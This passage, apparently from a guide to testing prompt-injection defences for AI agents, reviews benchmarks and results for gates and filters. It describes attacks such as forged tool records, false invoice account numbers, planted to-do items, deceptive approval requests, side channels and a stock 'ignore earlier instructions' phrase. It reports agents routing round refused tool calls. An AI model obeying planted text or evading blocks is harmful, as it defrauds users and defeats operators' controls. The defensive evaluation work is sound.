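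In another demonstration, the user asked a coding agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it was sound. The attacker's description of the change contained a forged record of the agent fetching the code, with harmless code as the result. The agent reviewed the harmless code and merged the real code without reading it. Most gates would have difficulty stopping this attack because the user authorised the merge and said which change to merge. The tool, the argument and the argument's origin are therefore all legitimate, and only the reason for merging is false. To catch the attack, a gate has to track which data influenced the decision to act, as well as which data went into the call.

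To compare defences, Choi and colleagues added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and ran them on agents using GPT-5.2. The benchmark's existing instruction injections almost never worked on this model, succeeding in 0.2% of runs without an added defence and at most 0.7% with one. The new attacks did much better:

| Defence | What it relies on | ASR for agent data injection |
|---|---|---|
| None added | The model's own training | 49.1% |
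| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | A filter on incoming text | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A model that judges whether actions fit the request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | A plan made before the agent reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Randomised field names | Codes the attacker cannot guess | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policies | A fixed program | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal mode | A fixed program and data policies | 23.1% |
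| Progent | Rules on tools and arguments | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | As normal mode, plus tracking of indirect influence | 0.0% |

Prompt Guard flagged none of the 108 attacks, although it flagged about a third of the instruction injections. Progent stopped an attack when its policy happened to restrict the corrupted argument. CaMeL without policies failed when the forged records caused its quarantined model to extract the wrong value, which the fixed program then used.

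The result for CaMeL's normal mode is partly due to a bug. Its policies should have caught some of these attacks, but the code dropped the label on untrusted data when the quarantined model extracted a value from it. Strict mode stopped every attack but completed only 36.5% of user tasks when there was no attack, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent.

Most of the attacks that still worked when field names were randomised added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an invented transaction in a history that the user wanted totalled. The attacker hardly needs to forge a format in these cases, because a plausible false entry may be enough.

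### Misleading text as the output

A passage planted in a document can make an agent's summary false without causing any tool call beyond the one that opens the document. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers explicitly list such harms as a non-goal, along with injections that use the agent's reply to give the user an instruction. A successful attack of this kind therefore doesn't contradict CaMeL's security claim, but it matters to an operator whose users act on the agent's replies.

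Such attacks are common in the research literature. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 6 of the 37 attack papers describe attacks meant to change the score given by an automated evaluator or reviewer. Most of the systems attacked in these papers are single-purpose applications with no tools to misuse, and the only harm comes from the text they produce.

A gate can be extended to cover replies. For their tests of CaMeL, Choi and colleagues wrote policies that also detected unsafe data reaching the final answer. But a summary of an untrusted document has to contain untrusted data, and a record of where the data came from doesn't show whether the summary is fair. To cover this class of attack, testers have to score the reply itself, for instance by checking whether it states a particular fact correctly.

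### Approvals won by deceiving the user

Many gates send an action to the user for approval when their rules don't settle whether to allow it. This is reasonable if the user can see what the action will do, but the agent usually writes the explanation, and an injected prompt may already have misled the agent.

Choi and colleagues found this in the products they attacked. The coding agents asked for approval before running a command, but they also displayed their reasoning, which included the claim that the maintainer had recommended it. Claude in Chrome asked for confirmation before clicking but didn't identify the element. Automated review had a similar weakness. AlignmentCheck referred 14 of the 108 attacks to a person, but only one referral identified the planted data as the problem. The other 13 gave unrelated reasons, so the reviewer could easily dismiss the warning.

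Repetition makes this worse, because people who see many requests start approving them without much thought. Narisetty and colleagues consider this part of the deepest open problem in the area. Some tasks require an agent to act on what a stranger wrote, such as adding a meeting to a calendar when someone proposes it by email, and nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks can be made secure.

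The tester also has to decide what the simulated user does. When attack B meets a provenance gate that asks for confirmation, a user who approves everything lets every such theft through, while one who refuses everything stops them all but also leaves the genuine bill unpaid. Progent's developers tested adaptive attacks with a user who approves everything, which gives a worst case. Reporting results for both kinds of user shows how much of the protection depends on the user. Narisetty and colleagues also recommend reporting how often the gate asks for confirmation, since users who are asked about every payment will soon click yes out of habit.

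### Persuading a model that writes the policy

In their test on Qwen2.5-7B, Narisetty and colleagues also attacked the model that updates Progent's policy. They planted text describing the malicious call as a routine, already authorised step, hoping the model would add it to the list of permitted calls.

The attack did no better than the standard one, with an average ASR of 2.6% compared with 4.2%. ASR rose from 1.9% to 3.7% on banking tasks, a difference the researchers consider too small to count as a bypass, and fell from 10.8% to 4.2% on Slack tasks. They suspect that the gentler wording, chosen to look harmless to the policy model, made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. If so, many of the attacks failed because the agent ignored them, and the result is weak evidence of how easily the policy model can be fooled. They also cite ASRs of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% from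 similar attacks that Progent's developers ran with GPT-4o.

A more direct test would give the planted text to the policy model alone and record whether the new policy permits the attacker's call. That would show whether an attack failed because the policy model was strong or because the agent did not act on the planted text.

Xiang and colleagues accept that a model will sometimes have to make security decisions, and propose restricting what it reads. The model would see a structured description of the proposed change to the plan or policy instead of the raw email or web page, which would give the attacker far less room to persuade it. The restriction would not necessarily help with attack B, because a request to permit one transfer to one account looks the same whether or not the account is genuine.

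### Side channels

A side channel reveals information through a side effect of the agent's work rather than through the data it sends. For example, an agent might visit a supplier's website once for each unpaid bill in a private list. Every visit is permitted and carries no private data, but the supplier can count the visits in its server log and learn how many bills are unpaid.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes such leaks through loop counts, timing and error behaviour, which CaMeL's data flow controls do not block on their own. For loops, it suggests capping the number of repetitions, combining the requests into one, or applying strict mode whenever a secret determines the count. In strict mode, the gate would either block calls that change something or ask the user first.

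According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working leaks against their own system, one through an indirect dependency between values and one through an error that the attacker triggers. The developers also discussed a timing channel, which their implementation mitigates. A test of whether private data can escape therefore cannot rely on a clean record of tool arguments alone.

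### How much the user leaves open

Whether an attack needs to break any rule depends partly on the user's request. Ma and colleagues sort tasks by task specification, meaning how much of the action the user states. In a fully specified task, the user gives the action and all its details, for example by asking the agent to change their address to one they provide. Questions whose answer the request itself determines also count as fully specified. In a parameter-open task, the user names the action but leaves some details to outside content, as in the bill task. In an action-open task, outside content determines the action itself. For example, the user might ask the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address.

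They labelled 57 AgentDojo tasks by hand and calculated ASR for each level. The table gives their results for GPT-4o-mini. The static attack is AgentDojo's standard one, and the adaptive attack uses injections that another model rewrote based on which earlier versions worked.

| Defence and attack | Action open | Parameter open | Fully specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, static | 87.5% | 63.9% | 43.3% |
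| No defence, adaptive | 79.2% | 60.5% | 32.3% |
| PIGuard (filter), adaptive | 54.2% | 31.1% | 17.3% |
| ProtectAI (filter), adaptive | 45.8% | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| DataFilter (filter), adaptive | 54.2% | 38.2% | 20.5% |
| Progent (gate), adaptive | 8.3% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| DRIFT (gate), adaptive | 4.2% | 8.0% | 3.9% |
| ROPE (gate), adaptive | 8.3% | 4.6% | 3.1% |

The filters do worst when the user has delegated the most. If the user has asked the agent to carry out a to-do list, the attacker can add an item to it, and a filter has no obvious way to tell that item from the genuine ones. Something similar can happen in parameter-open tasks. Ma and colleagues describe a run in which a user asked the agent to pay a bill while PIGuard screened the file. PIGuard removed nearly all of the standard injection. The adaptive version looked like ordinary payment details and had no sentence that read as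 a command. PIGuard passed it unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker and reported that it had settled the bill.

Progent, DRIFT and ROPE stay at or below 11% at every level on the three models in the main results. An appendix reports a higher figure for Progent, 20.8% on action-open tasks with DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

These percentages are less precise than they look, because the four action-open tasks produce only 24 attack cases. Each case changes the rate by about four percentage points, and the exception for Progent amounts to five successful attacks. The levels also differ in their mix of applications. Thirteen of the 17 fully specified tasks come from the travel application and none from Slack, where the static attack on GPT-4o-mini worked far more often (71.4% against 43.6%). Differences between applications could therefore explain part of the gap between levels. The order of the levels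 still holds within banking, where adaptive attacks on an undefended Gemini-2.5-Flash agent succeeded 66.7%, 23.2% and 13.9% of the time, although the first figure comes from a single user task.

On AgentDyn, the second benchmark, the pattern held for GitHub and shopping tasks but not for everyday-assistant tasks, where undefended GPT-4o-mini had an ASR above 66% at every level. Ma and colleagues suggest that in those tasks the agent reads about the same amount of planted text whatever the user specified. If that is right, attack success depends partly on how much attacker text a task leads the agent to read, and task specification only roughly predicts that amount.

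Still, the difference between filters and gates is large, because rewriting an injection to look like ordinary data helps much less against a gate, which checks the action, than against a filter, which checks the wording. Most of these attacks were disguised only in their wording. If, as Xiang and colleagues argue, benchmark attackers usually want an action quite unlike the one the user requested, a gate can stop them however innocent the text looks. The low figures here don't show that gates resist attacks whose actions are themselves permitted. Progent's 22.2% against forged data is a better indication of that, although it comes from a different model and can't be compared directly.

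The restrictions that protect against attacks also block work the user has delegated. Ma and colleagues explain that for many action-open tasks, Progent and DRIFT permit only tools that read. The agent can open the to-do list but can't act on it for either the attacker or the user. This barely affects AgentDojo scores, since a gate could fail all four action-open tasks and lose only 7 points of benign utility out of 100.

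Wang and colleagues make the same complaint about benchmarks in general. They think benchmarks make defences that block outside content look better than they are, because so few tasks require the agent to decide what to do from what it reads. An evaluator can correct for this by reporting both ASR and benign utility at each level. If an agent's real users mostly leave such decisions to the agent, a good average over fully specified tasks is poor evidence of how the defence will perform for them.

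### Whether a false invoice counts as injection

A strong objection is that attack B is invoice fraud and not prompt injection, because even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would make the same payment. On this view, the remedy is to verify the payee, as businesses already do.

The strength of this objection depends on whether one defines injection by its mechanism or its result. Choi and colleagues define agent data injection by mechanism, since the model must mistake untrusted data for trusted data. They distinguish it from concurrent work in which applicants hide invented experience in their CVs, because there the model correctly reads the false content as untrusted data. By that test, a plain false account number doesn't seem to count as agent data injection either. But their threat model also requires the agent's actions to match the user's intentions whatever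 the outside content contains, and attack B plainly violates that. Ma and colleagues define the attacker's goal by its result, so attack B falls within their definition.

An evaluator can leave the definition unsettled if they state in advance which harms the architecture is supposed to prevent and report attacks outside that scope separately instead of dropping them. A vendor may reasonably say that its gate stops unrequested transfers but does not authenticate invoices, so the customer knows that invoices must be authenticated some other way.

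A careful human is a useful standard for the harms in scope. Xiang and colleagues note that human assistants also fall for phishing emails, yet would not obey an obviously malicious instruction in an unrelated social media post. They conclude that a general-purpose agent should make low-effort attacks unlikely to succeed and high-effort ones harder to carry out, even if it can't be perfectly secure. They argue this in a position paper and report no trial with human assistants.

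For the bill, the standard depends on what the agent could have checked. If the user's payment history shows the same company with a different account number, a careful clerk would question the change, so an agent that pays without comment has failed. If the bill is the company's first and the agent can't check the number elsewhere, a clerk could do little more than ask the user or telephone the supplier. An agent that stops and asks has done as well as the clerk, and one that pays has made a mistake some clerks would also make. The tester should run both versions, because an architecture that fails only the second has a much narrower weakness than one that fails both.

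## Designing a fair comparison between defended and undefended agents

A tester can find out whether a gate reduces prompt injection by running the same agent with and without it and comparing the results. The comparison is fair only if the gate is the only difference between the two sets of runs. Some of the attacks must also succeed without the gate, because otherwise the comparison can't show whether the gate helps.

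### Stating the claim and fixing everything else

The tester should write down a specific claim before running anything, because "the gate works" is too vague to test. For the bill agent, the claim might be that, with a given model and policy, the gate lowers the ASR of attack A while reducing benign utility by no more than five points. The claim has to name the attack because a gate with no rule on recipients would not stop attack B.

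The tester then keeps the model version, system prompt, tools, tasks, attack texts, sampling settings and step limit the same for both agents. The step limit is easy to overlook. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) reports runs in which a DeepSeek agent finished the user's task before acting on the injection, up to 12 steps after reading it. A tight step limit would have made those runs look safe. A gate that uses up steps on refused calls could also look better than it is, because the agent would reach the limit sooner.

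Changing only the gate can be difficult because many gates come with their own prompts and models. CaMeL, for example, replaces the agent's planner, so a fall in ASR might come from the new planner rather than the policies. A third set of runs, with the gate installed but every call permitted, separates the effect of the rules from that of the other changes.

The Progent test by Narisetty and colleagues follows much of this design. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications, paired them with every attacker goal, and used the same cases in every condition. They had the small Qwen2.5-7B model write Progent's policies, whereas Progent's developers had used GPT-4o. The comparison can still be fair, but its result applies to Progent with a weaker policy writer.

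The evaluators ran the standard attack with and without Progent, but ran their adaptive attack only with it. Running the adaptive attack on the undefended agent as well would have tested their suspicion that the attack's gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey.

### Matching cases and repeating them

A matched case is one combination of user task, attacker goal, entry point and attack text, which the tester runs with the gate off and with it on, from the same starting state. Suppose 100 matched cases give these invented results:

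| | Attack succeeds with the gate | Attack fails with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack succeeds without the gate** | 8 | 32 |
| **Attack fails without the gate** | 2 | 58 |

ASR falls from 40% to 10%. The matched table also shows that two attacks succeeded only with the gate on, and the tester should read those logs closely. In 58 cases the attack failed both with and without the gate, so these cases provide no evidence that the gate stops anything. Statistical tests for matched cases use the same counts. The tester also runs each user task with and without the gate when there is no attack, to measure how much the gate reduces benign utility.

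Comparing one defended run with one undefended run can mislead, because a model may respond differently to the same input. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) found that a model given the same context sometimes refused an attack and sometimes complied. Narisetty and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which is meant to remove most of the randomness, and repeated their study three times. On Slack tasks without defenses, the attack success rate still had a standard deviation of 6.2 points around a mean of 58.3%.

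Repeated runs measure how stable a result is for the cases tested, but they do not broaden the test. Twenty runs of one bill task, for example, provide evidence about only that task.

### Removing one component at a time

Most architectures have several parts, and an overall score does not show which ones protect the agent. In an ablation, the tester removes one part, reruns the matched cases, restores the part and removes another. With Progent, the tester might first stop the policy from changing during a run, then replace the model-written policy with one written by a person.

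Ablation can undervalue parts that overlap. If a content filter and a gate would each stop the same attack, removing either one leaves the attack success rate unchanged, and both look useless. The overlap shows up when each part is also tested alone, in addition to being removed from the full system.

### Floor effects

When attacks rarely succeed against the undefended agent, a good defence scores about the same as a useless one, which is called a floor effect. Ma and colleagues found this with Claude Haiku 4.5. AgentDojo's standard static attack succeeded in only 0.3% of runs with no defence, so every defence they added looked good on that model. A vendor who ran only this test could truthfully report an ASR below 1% for a product that did nothing.

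Even when attacks rarely succeed against the undefended agent, a comparison can show how much a defence reduces utility. DRIFT lowered Haiku's benign utility by 25 points, although the static attack it was meant to stop rarely worked without the defence.

The office tasks in the Progent test are a more extreme case, with an ASR of 0% in every condition. A broken test could also produce all zeros, so Narisetty and colleagues examined a run. The user had asked how many appointments they had on a certain day. The calendar tool returned the injection inside an event description, so the attack did reach the model, but the agent ignored it and answered the question. The researchers suggest that a small model asked only to read and summarise tends to carry on answering, whereas in banking and Slack tasks it is already taking actions. This explanation is plausible, but they describe only one such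 run.

Including those zeros also lowers the average ASR. Across the three applications, mean ASR fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, a drop of 21.6 points. Without the office tasks, it fell from 38.7% to 6.4%, a drop of 32.3 points. The reduction is about sixfold either way, so the ratio alone does not show that a third of the applications contributed nothing to it.

The simplest precaution is to run the undefended agent first. If the attacks almost never work against it, the tester needs stronger attacks or a more susceptible model. Stronger attacks are usually the better choice, because an operator who plans to deploy Haiku needs test results for that model.

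If a tester keeps only the cases in which the attack succeeded against the undefended agent, some of those successes will have been luck, and the attack success rate (ASR) would fall on a second run even with no defence. The tester therefore has to rerun the undefended agent on the selected cases and use the new results for the comparison.

### Checking that the agent can do what the attacker wants

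To check whether the agent can carry out the attacker's goal, the tester gives that goal to the undefended agent as an ordinary user request, with no injection and no other task. If the agent can't transfer money to a named account when its own user asks, its failure to do so for an attacker isn't evidence that it is secure.

Narisetty and colleagues ran this check on the office tasks, and the agent could achieve three of the six attacker goals, so incapacity can't entirely explain the zeros there. But the agent probably couldn't achieve the other three. Because every goal was paired with every task, ASR could hardly have exceeded 50% even if the agent had followed every injected instruction.

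A weak agent can therefore appear safe even when its benign utility is high, because the user's task may be a single lookup while the attacker's goal takes several steps. In the calendar example, the injected instructions were to find a security code, email it to a stranger and delete the original message. An agent that can read a calendar but can't complete that sequence will have high benign utility and a low ASR. The apparent protection could disappear when the operator upgrades to a more capable model.

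When a direct request fails, the tester should read the log to see whether the model refused or was unable to comply. The model may have refused to send a security code to a stranger even though its user asked. Such a refusal is a real protection and should be counted separately from incapacity. A successful direct request is also limited evidence, because the agent may achieve the goal in isolation but fail when it has to combine it with the user's task.

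A poor attack has a low success rate, just as an attack on a weak agent does. In one of Wang's scenarios, an injection telling the agent to obtain higher privileges and then use them succeeded in 2 of 132 runs across five models. Wang attributes this mainly to the attack text, which was openly hostile and needed two steps, and does not claim that the models resist such attacks in general.

### Finding where an attack stopped

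Once an attack has failed, the log can show how far it got. For attack A, the tester can ask four questions:

| Question | Evidence in the log | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model read the text? | The attacker's text is in the context sent to the model | A filter removed it, or it was never delivered |
| Did the model adopt the instruction? | Its plan or notes include a second transfer | The model ignored the text |
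| Did it attempt the action? | It calls the transfer tool with the attacker's account | It dropped the plan or made a faulty call |
| Did the gate block the action? | The gate refuses the call and no money moves | If the call went through, the attack succeeded |

A run tests the gate only if the agent attempts an action the gate should block. If 100 attacked runs produce five attempted transfers and the gate blocks all five, the attack success rate (ASR) is 0/100, but the evidence for the gate is 5/5. The other 95 attacks failed because the model did not attempt a transfer.

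Attack B contains no instruction for the model to follow, but it is easy to trace. The false account number comes only from the attack, so the tester can search for it in the file, the model's notes and the transfer call.

Wang used the same idea with a canary, a random string placed in each injection so that software could track it. The study covered 764 runs on five models, including 256 without an attack. In the most useful scenario, one agent reads a poisoned web page and writes a summary to shared memory, and another agent reads the summary and sends a report. Wang recorded whether the canary appeared in a tool result, in the summary, in what the second agent read, and in an outgoing tool call, and counted the attack as successful if it appeared in an outgoing call.

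Every model read the canary, but they differed in what they wrote down:

| Model playing both agents | Runs | Canary in the summary | Canary in an outgoing call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The Claude models left the canary out of the summary, so the attack ended there. A tester who looked only at the outgoing calls might have credited the second agent with stopping the attack, even though that agent never saw the canary. When GPT-5-mini included the canary in the summary, no later step stopped the attack.

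These are pilot-sized results. Eight successes in eight runs are statistically compatible with a true rate of about 68%, and runs of one scenario at temperature 0 are nearly copies of each other. The canary is also an imperfect measure of the attack. A summary that dropped the meaningless string but kept the instruction in other words would count as safe, while an agent that quoted the string in its report to warn the user would count as compromised.

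Wang also tested a keyword filter on memory writes, a classifier, spotlighting (which marks untrusted text) and all three together. Every attack still succeeded on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek in the two scenarios reported. Wang attributes this to each defence being applied in the wrong place. The classifier, for instance, checked outgoing queries, while the injections arrived in tool results.

That explanation fits the classifier better than it fits the other defences. Wang describes spotlighting as wrapping tool results, and these injections were in tool results. The memory filter reportedly missed text loaded before the session began, but in the summary scenario the agent wrote the canary to memory itself. The sample is also small. Wang gives eight runs per cell, but the study's 80 defended attack runs are too few for eight in each of the 16 combinations of defence, model and scenario.

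### Separating the model's refusals from the software's blocks

Han recorded attacks at a gateway that relays messages between the agent's software and the model and saves every request and response. The agent cannot edit this record, which shows what the model read and what it tried to do.

The attacker in this study was another agent, authorised to send tasks through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). It tried to persuade the target to install a program that would give the attacker access to files. Han ran three versions of the attack on three agent programs (Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code), each with five models, and repeated every combination 20 times. The 900 runs divide as follows:

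| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The model refused or did only the harmless part | 50.1% |
| The model began the harmful part, then stopped by itself | 13.8% |
| The model complied, but the agent's software blocked the action | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 27.0% |

An AI judge classified each run twice. The two judgements agreed on 806 runs, and a person settled the other 94. Han also labelled a sample of 90 runs by hand, and the judge's classifications matched Han's about 94% of the time.

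ASR covers only the last row, but an operator also needs the other rows to decide what to strengthen. Attacks succeeded less often on OpenClaw (24% of runs) than on Claude Code (45%), even though the models refused less often inside OpenClaw (35% of runs, compared with 46%). In one version of the attack, the model kimi-k2.7-code never refused inside OpenClaw, but the attack failed every time because the software blocked it. Inside Claude Code, the same model and attack gave an ASR of 100%. An operator who loosened OpenClaw's rules on the assumption that the model was resisting could remove the protection that was stopping the attack.

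Han found that models often tried another route after a tool call was refused, such as writing a file through the terminal when the file tool blocked the write. The tester therefore has to follow each run to its end and check the final state of the system. Otherwise, the test will count a refused call followed by a successful workaround as a block.

Han chose the attacks to produce a spread of outcomes, so the percentages apply to this set of attacks and not to agents in general. The attacker could also send tasks directly, and so had more access than a stranger who only plants text in a bill.

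### Why the stopping point may not be the cause

A log can record that a model refused without recording why. On Hermes, attacks succeeded in only 12% of runs, and the models refused in 69%. The captured requests show that Hermes puts a warning before every message from another agent, saying that the message is untrusted and that the model should not follow instructions inside it, which may explain the refusals. OpenClaw only notes where the message came from, and Claude Code adds nothing.

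Han tested this by ablation, using one version of the attack and the model deepseek-v4-pro. The attack failed in all 20 runs with the warning and succeeded in 60% of 20 runs with neutral wording. Han also tried adding warnings where Hermes had none. A warning on tool descriptions cut a malicious tool's success rate from 95% to zero, and one on stored memories cut a planted memory's success rate from 35% to zero, with 20 runs in each condition.

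The table of outcomes attributes these refusals to the model, but much of the difference came from a line of text that the agent's software added. An operator who concluded that the model itself was safe and moved it to another agent program could lose that protection.

The size of the effect is less certain. Han chose this combination of attack and model because it showed the largest difference between Hermes and the other programs, so the warning probably has a smaller effect elsewhere. The neutral wording also called the message "routine", which is mildly reassuring, so the ablation compared a warning with a reassurance. A further condition with no label would have separated their effects.

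### Defences that raise susceptibility

A defence can also make an agent easier to attack. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, tested six defences on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using 16 user tasks, nine attacker goals and four kinds of attack, or 576 cases for each condition. They report a hijack rate, the share of cases in which the agent calls the tool the attacker wanted. For Qwen-3-14B, it rose with every defence:

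| Defence | Hijack rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | |
| Repeating the user's request after the data | 83.0% | +1.0 |
| A model that judges the content | 83.9% | +1.9 |
| A warning in the prompt | 86.3% | +4.3 |
| Keyword filter | 86.5% | +4.5 |
| Paraphrasing the data | 86.8% | +4.9 |
| Spotlighting | 88.7% | +6.8 |

The smallest rise was six more hijacked cases out of 576, which could easily be chance. Spotlighting added 39, which is harder to attribute to chance, although the cases are not independent because they share the same few tasks and goals. Results also differed between attacks, which the overall figures don't show. Repeating the user's request lowered the hijack rate for disguised injections from 93.1% to 88.2%, but raised it from 68.1% to 73.6% for injections modelled on an older benchmark, InjecAgent.

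Zhu and colleagues suggest that the defences distract the model. The hijack rates are consistent with that but don't test it. A control that added harmless text of the same length would help show whether the wording of a defence matters or only the presence of extra text.

The results from the other two models in this comparison don't show how general the effect is. Without a defence, the hijack rate was already 97.4% on Qwen-2.5-14B and 99.7% on Mistral-7B, so a harmful defence could barely have raised it. This ceiling effect is the reverse of the problem with Haiku. All three models are also small by current standards, and the tasks come from a single application.

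None of the six defences was a structural gate. Gates can cause harm in other ways. For example, DRIFT's guessed checklist caused Lily's summary to be sent to a made-up address with no attacker involved. A tester who ran only attacked cases could miss an error like that.

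## Choosing a benchmark and repairing its faults

Even a carefully matched comparison can produce a wrong result if the benchmark is faulty. A benchmark supplies the user tasks, the simulated tools, the places where attack text goes, and the code that decides whether the user and the attacker succeeded. A mistake in any of these affects the score of every defence tested on the benchmark.

Developers of defences have mostly used InjecAgent, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, which all date from 2024. AgentDyn and DTap followed in 2026. The five benchmarks differ a good deal in what they count as a successful attack.

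### Benchmarks that count tool calls

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests a single point in an agent's work, when the model reads a tool's response and chooses its next step. The benchmark assumes the agent has already called the right tool for the user's request, and supplies a prewritten response with the attacker's instruction in a field that a stranger could fill in. In one case, the user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one review contains an instruction to book an appointment.

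Pairing 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions gives 1,054 cases. Thirty of the instructions are to cause direct harm, such as by unlocking the user's front door, and the attack succeeds if the agent's next action is to call the harmful tool. The other 32 are to fetch private data and then email it to the attacker, and the attack succeeds only if the agent takes both steps. GPT-4 generates the data that the first tool returns.

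Zhan and colleagues judge success from the model's output, so a call that a gate would have refused still counts as a success unless the tester moves the success check behind the gate. Their main attack success rate excludes invalid outputs, such as those in the wrong format, but they report a second rate that includes them. A tester comparing defences needs both, because a defence that garbles the model's output just shrinks the denominator of the main rate.

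*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers more entry points: the user's prompt, tool responses, stored memory and the system prompt. It simulates ten scenarios, including finance and autonomous driving, with over 400 tools, some of which are attack tools. An attack succeeds if the agent uses all the attack tools assigned to that case. The attacker can add tools to the agent's toolkit and, in some attacks, write part of its system prompt, whereas most other evaluations of indirect injection treat both as trusted.

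### Benchmarks that check the simulated world

AgentDojo simulates four applications (office work, Slack, travel and banking) whose data changes as the agent works. Some of this data, such as the text of a bill or an email, contains placeholders that the benchmark fills with attack text. Each user task has a function that compares the data before and after the run and inspects the agent's reply. Each attacker goal has a similar function. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes attack checks that use both the tool-call record and the resulting data.

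An attack's success depends heavily on where the injected text appears. Debenedetti and colleagues found that injections near the end of a tool's response worked best, with average success of up to 70% on GPT-4o. Attacks on the Slack tasks succeeded 92% of the time, which the researchers suggest is because the attacker controls so much of what the tools return there.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) keeps this design but makes the tasks longer and less predictable. Its 60 tasks cover shopping, GitHub and daily life, and pairing them with attacker goals gives 560 cases. The average task takes 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Every task requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a message telling it to enter a code sent by email.

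Li and colleagues also put attack text only where an attacker could plausibly write it. In one AgentDojo task, the attack text is in the main text of a personal website belonging to Dora, a harmless acquaintance of the user. Li and colleagues object that a defence can't tell whether Dora or a stranger wrote it. In AgentDyn, attack text on a web page appears only in an advertisement, since anyone can buy advertising space.

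*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the five, with more than 50 simulated services modelled on products such as Gmail, PayPal and Salesforce. It has 2,806 tasks without attacks, 1,998 with indirect attacks and 1,878 in which the user is the attacker. Attack text can arrive through the services' data, tool descriptions, skills (packaged instructions that an agent loads for particular jobs) or a combination of these. Judging programs inspect the simulated services afterwards, for instance to check whether PayPal processed an unauthorised payment.

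An automated attacker had up to ten attempts to write each attack, and the benchmark keeps attacks that succeeded against a surrogate agent, such as GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's agent framework. The attack success rate for any other agent therefore measures how well these attacks transfer to it, and an agent that resembles the surrogate may look worse than one that doesn't. Indirect attacks succeeded 55.7% of the time on Google's framework with Gemini 3 Pro and 25.2% on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. Chen and colleagues call Claude Code the most robust agent, but in their results indirect attacks succeeded less often on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 (17.7%).

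DTap does not measure utility under attack. The benchmark would not penalise a defence that shut the agent down whenever it detected an injection, even though an attacker could then stop the agent's work at will.

### Which attacks are missing

All five benchmarks contain attacks that call for an action the user's task doesn't need, like the password change in the bill example. Gates are at their best against these. Coverage of the other classes is patchy:

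| Benchmark | Beyond unneeded actions, it includes | Its standard attacks leave out |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Data theft in two steps | Misuse of the user's own tool, wrong values in requested actions, false replies |
| Agent Security Bench | Poisoned memory and altered system prompts | Wrong values, because its tools take no arguments |
| AgentDojo | Attacks that the task's own tools can carry out, in 17% of the original cases; some attacks through the reply | Wrong values tailored to the task, forged metadata |
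| AgentDyn | Attacks in tasks with genuine third-party instructions | Wrong values tailored to the task |
| DTap | Forged conversations, and chains of steps that each look harmless | Harm that leaves no mark on the simulated services |

Attack B, the altered account number, is so rare because of how most of these benchmarks generate cases. InjecAgent, AgentDojo and AgentDyn pair every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, so the goals have to make sense whatever the user asked for. Attack B only makes sense in a task that pays a bill, so someone has to write it for that task. Choi and colleagues did this when they added their 108 data injections to AgentDojo.

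DTap comes closest. In one of its examples, an item planted on a to-do list is to change the user's emergency contact to the attacker, and another item is to send a deposit to the emergency contact. Neither item looks suspicious alone, and the second doesn't name the attacker. In another example, a forged email thread makes it appear that the user has already approved sending out confidential data.

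To cover three of the missed classes, a tester has to build parts that none of the five provides as standard: a simulated user who can be deceived into approving an action, a policy-writing model for the attacker to persuade, and an outside observer who counts the agent's requests.

### The ServiceNow and Mila audit

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) set out to test a simple defence and ended up auditing the benchmarks. Most of them work at ServiceNow, a software company, or Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

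Their defence is a content filter that they call a sanitiser. A language model receives the user's request and each tool's output, and rewrites the output without anything that looks like an injection. The agent sees only the rewritten version. The researchers used the same prompt on every benchmark. They ran it on AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench, InjecAgent and τ-bench, a set of conversational tasks to which they added data-theft attacks. With GPT-4o as the agent, the results were:

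| Benchmark | ASR, no defence | ASR, sanitiser | Benign utility, no defence | Benign utility, sanitiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 74.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% | not measured | not measured |
| InjecAgent, reinforced attacks | 3.8% | 0.0% | not measured | not measured |
| τ-bench | 56.1% | 0.0% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

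Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim perfect security on all four benchmarks in their abstract, but this contradicts the 16.3% attack success rate on Agent Security Bench. They attribute the remaining successes to attack tools that do nothing harmful. The sanitiser does not remove requests to use these tools, and the benchmark counts any use of them as a successful attack. The loss of utility is also less certain than it appears from the table, because an appendix gives the sanitiser's benign utility on AgentDojo as 67.7%.

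An attack success rate of zero could mean that the defence is excellent or that the attacks are easy to spot. Bhagwatkar and colleagues favour the second explanation, and the stronger attacks they later wrote did get past the sanitiser. InjecAgent's results show that attacks can become less effective on newer models. Its reinforced version begins the attacker's request with a standard demand to ignore earlier instructions. This raised the success rate on GPT-4 from 24% to 47% in the original tests, but halved the rate on GPT-4o in the audit, perhaps because developers have trained newer models to resist such wording.

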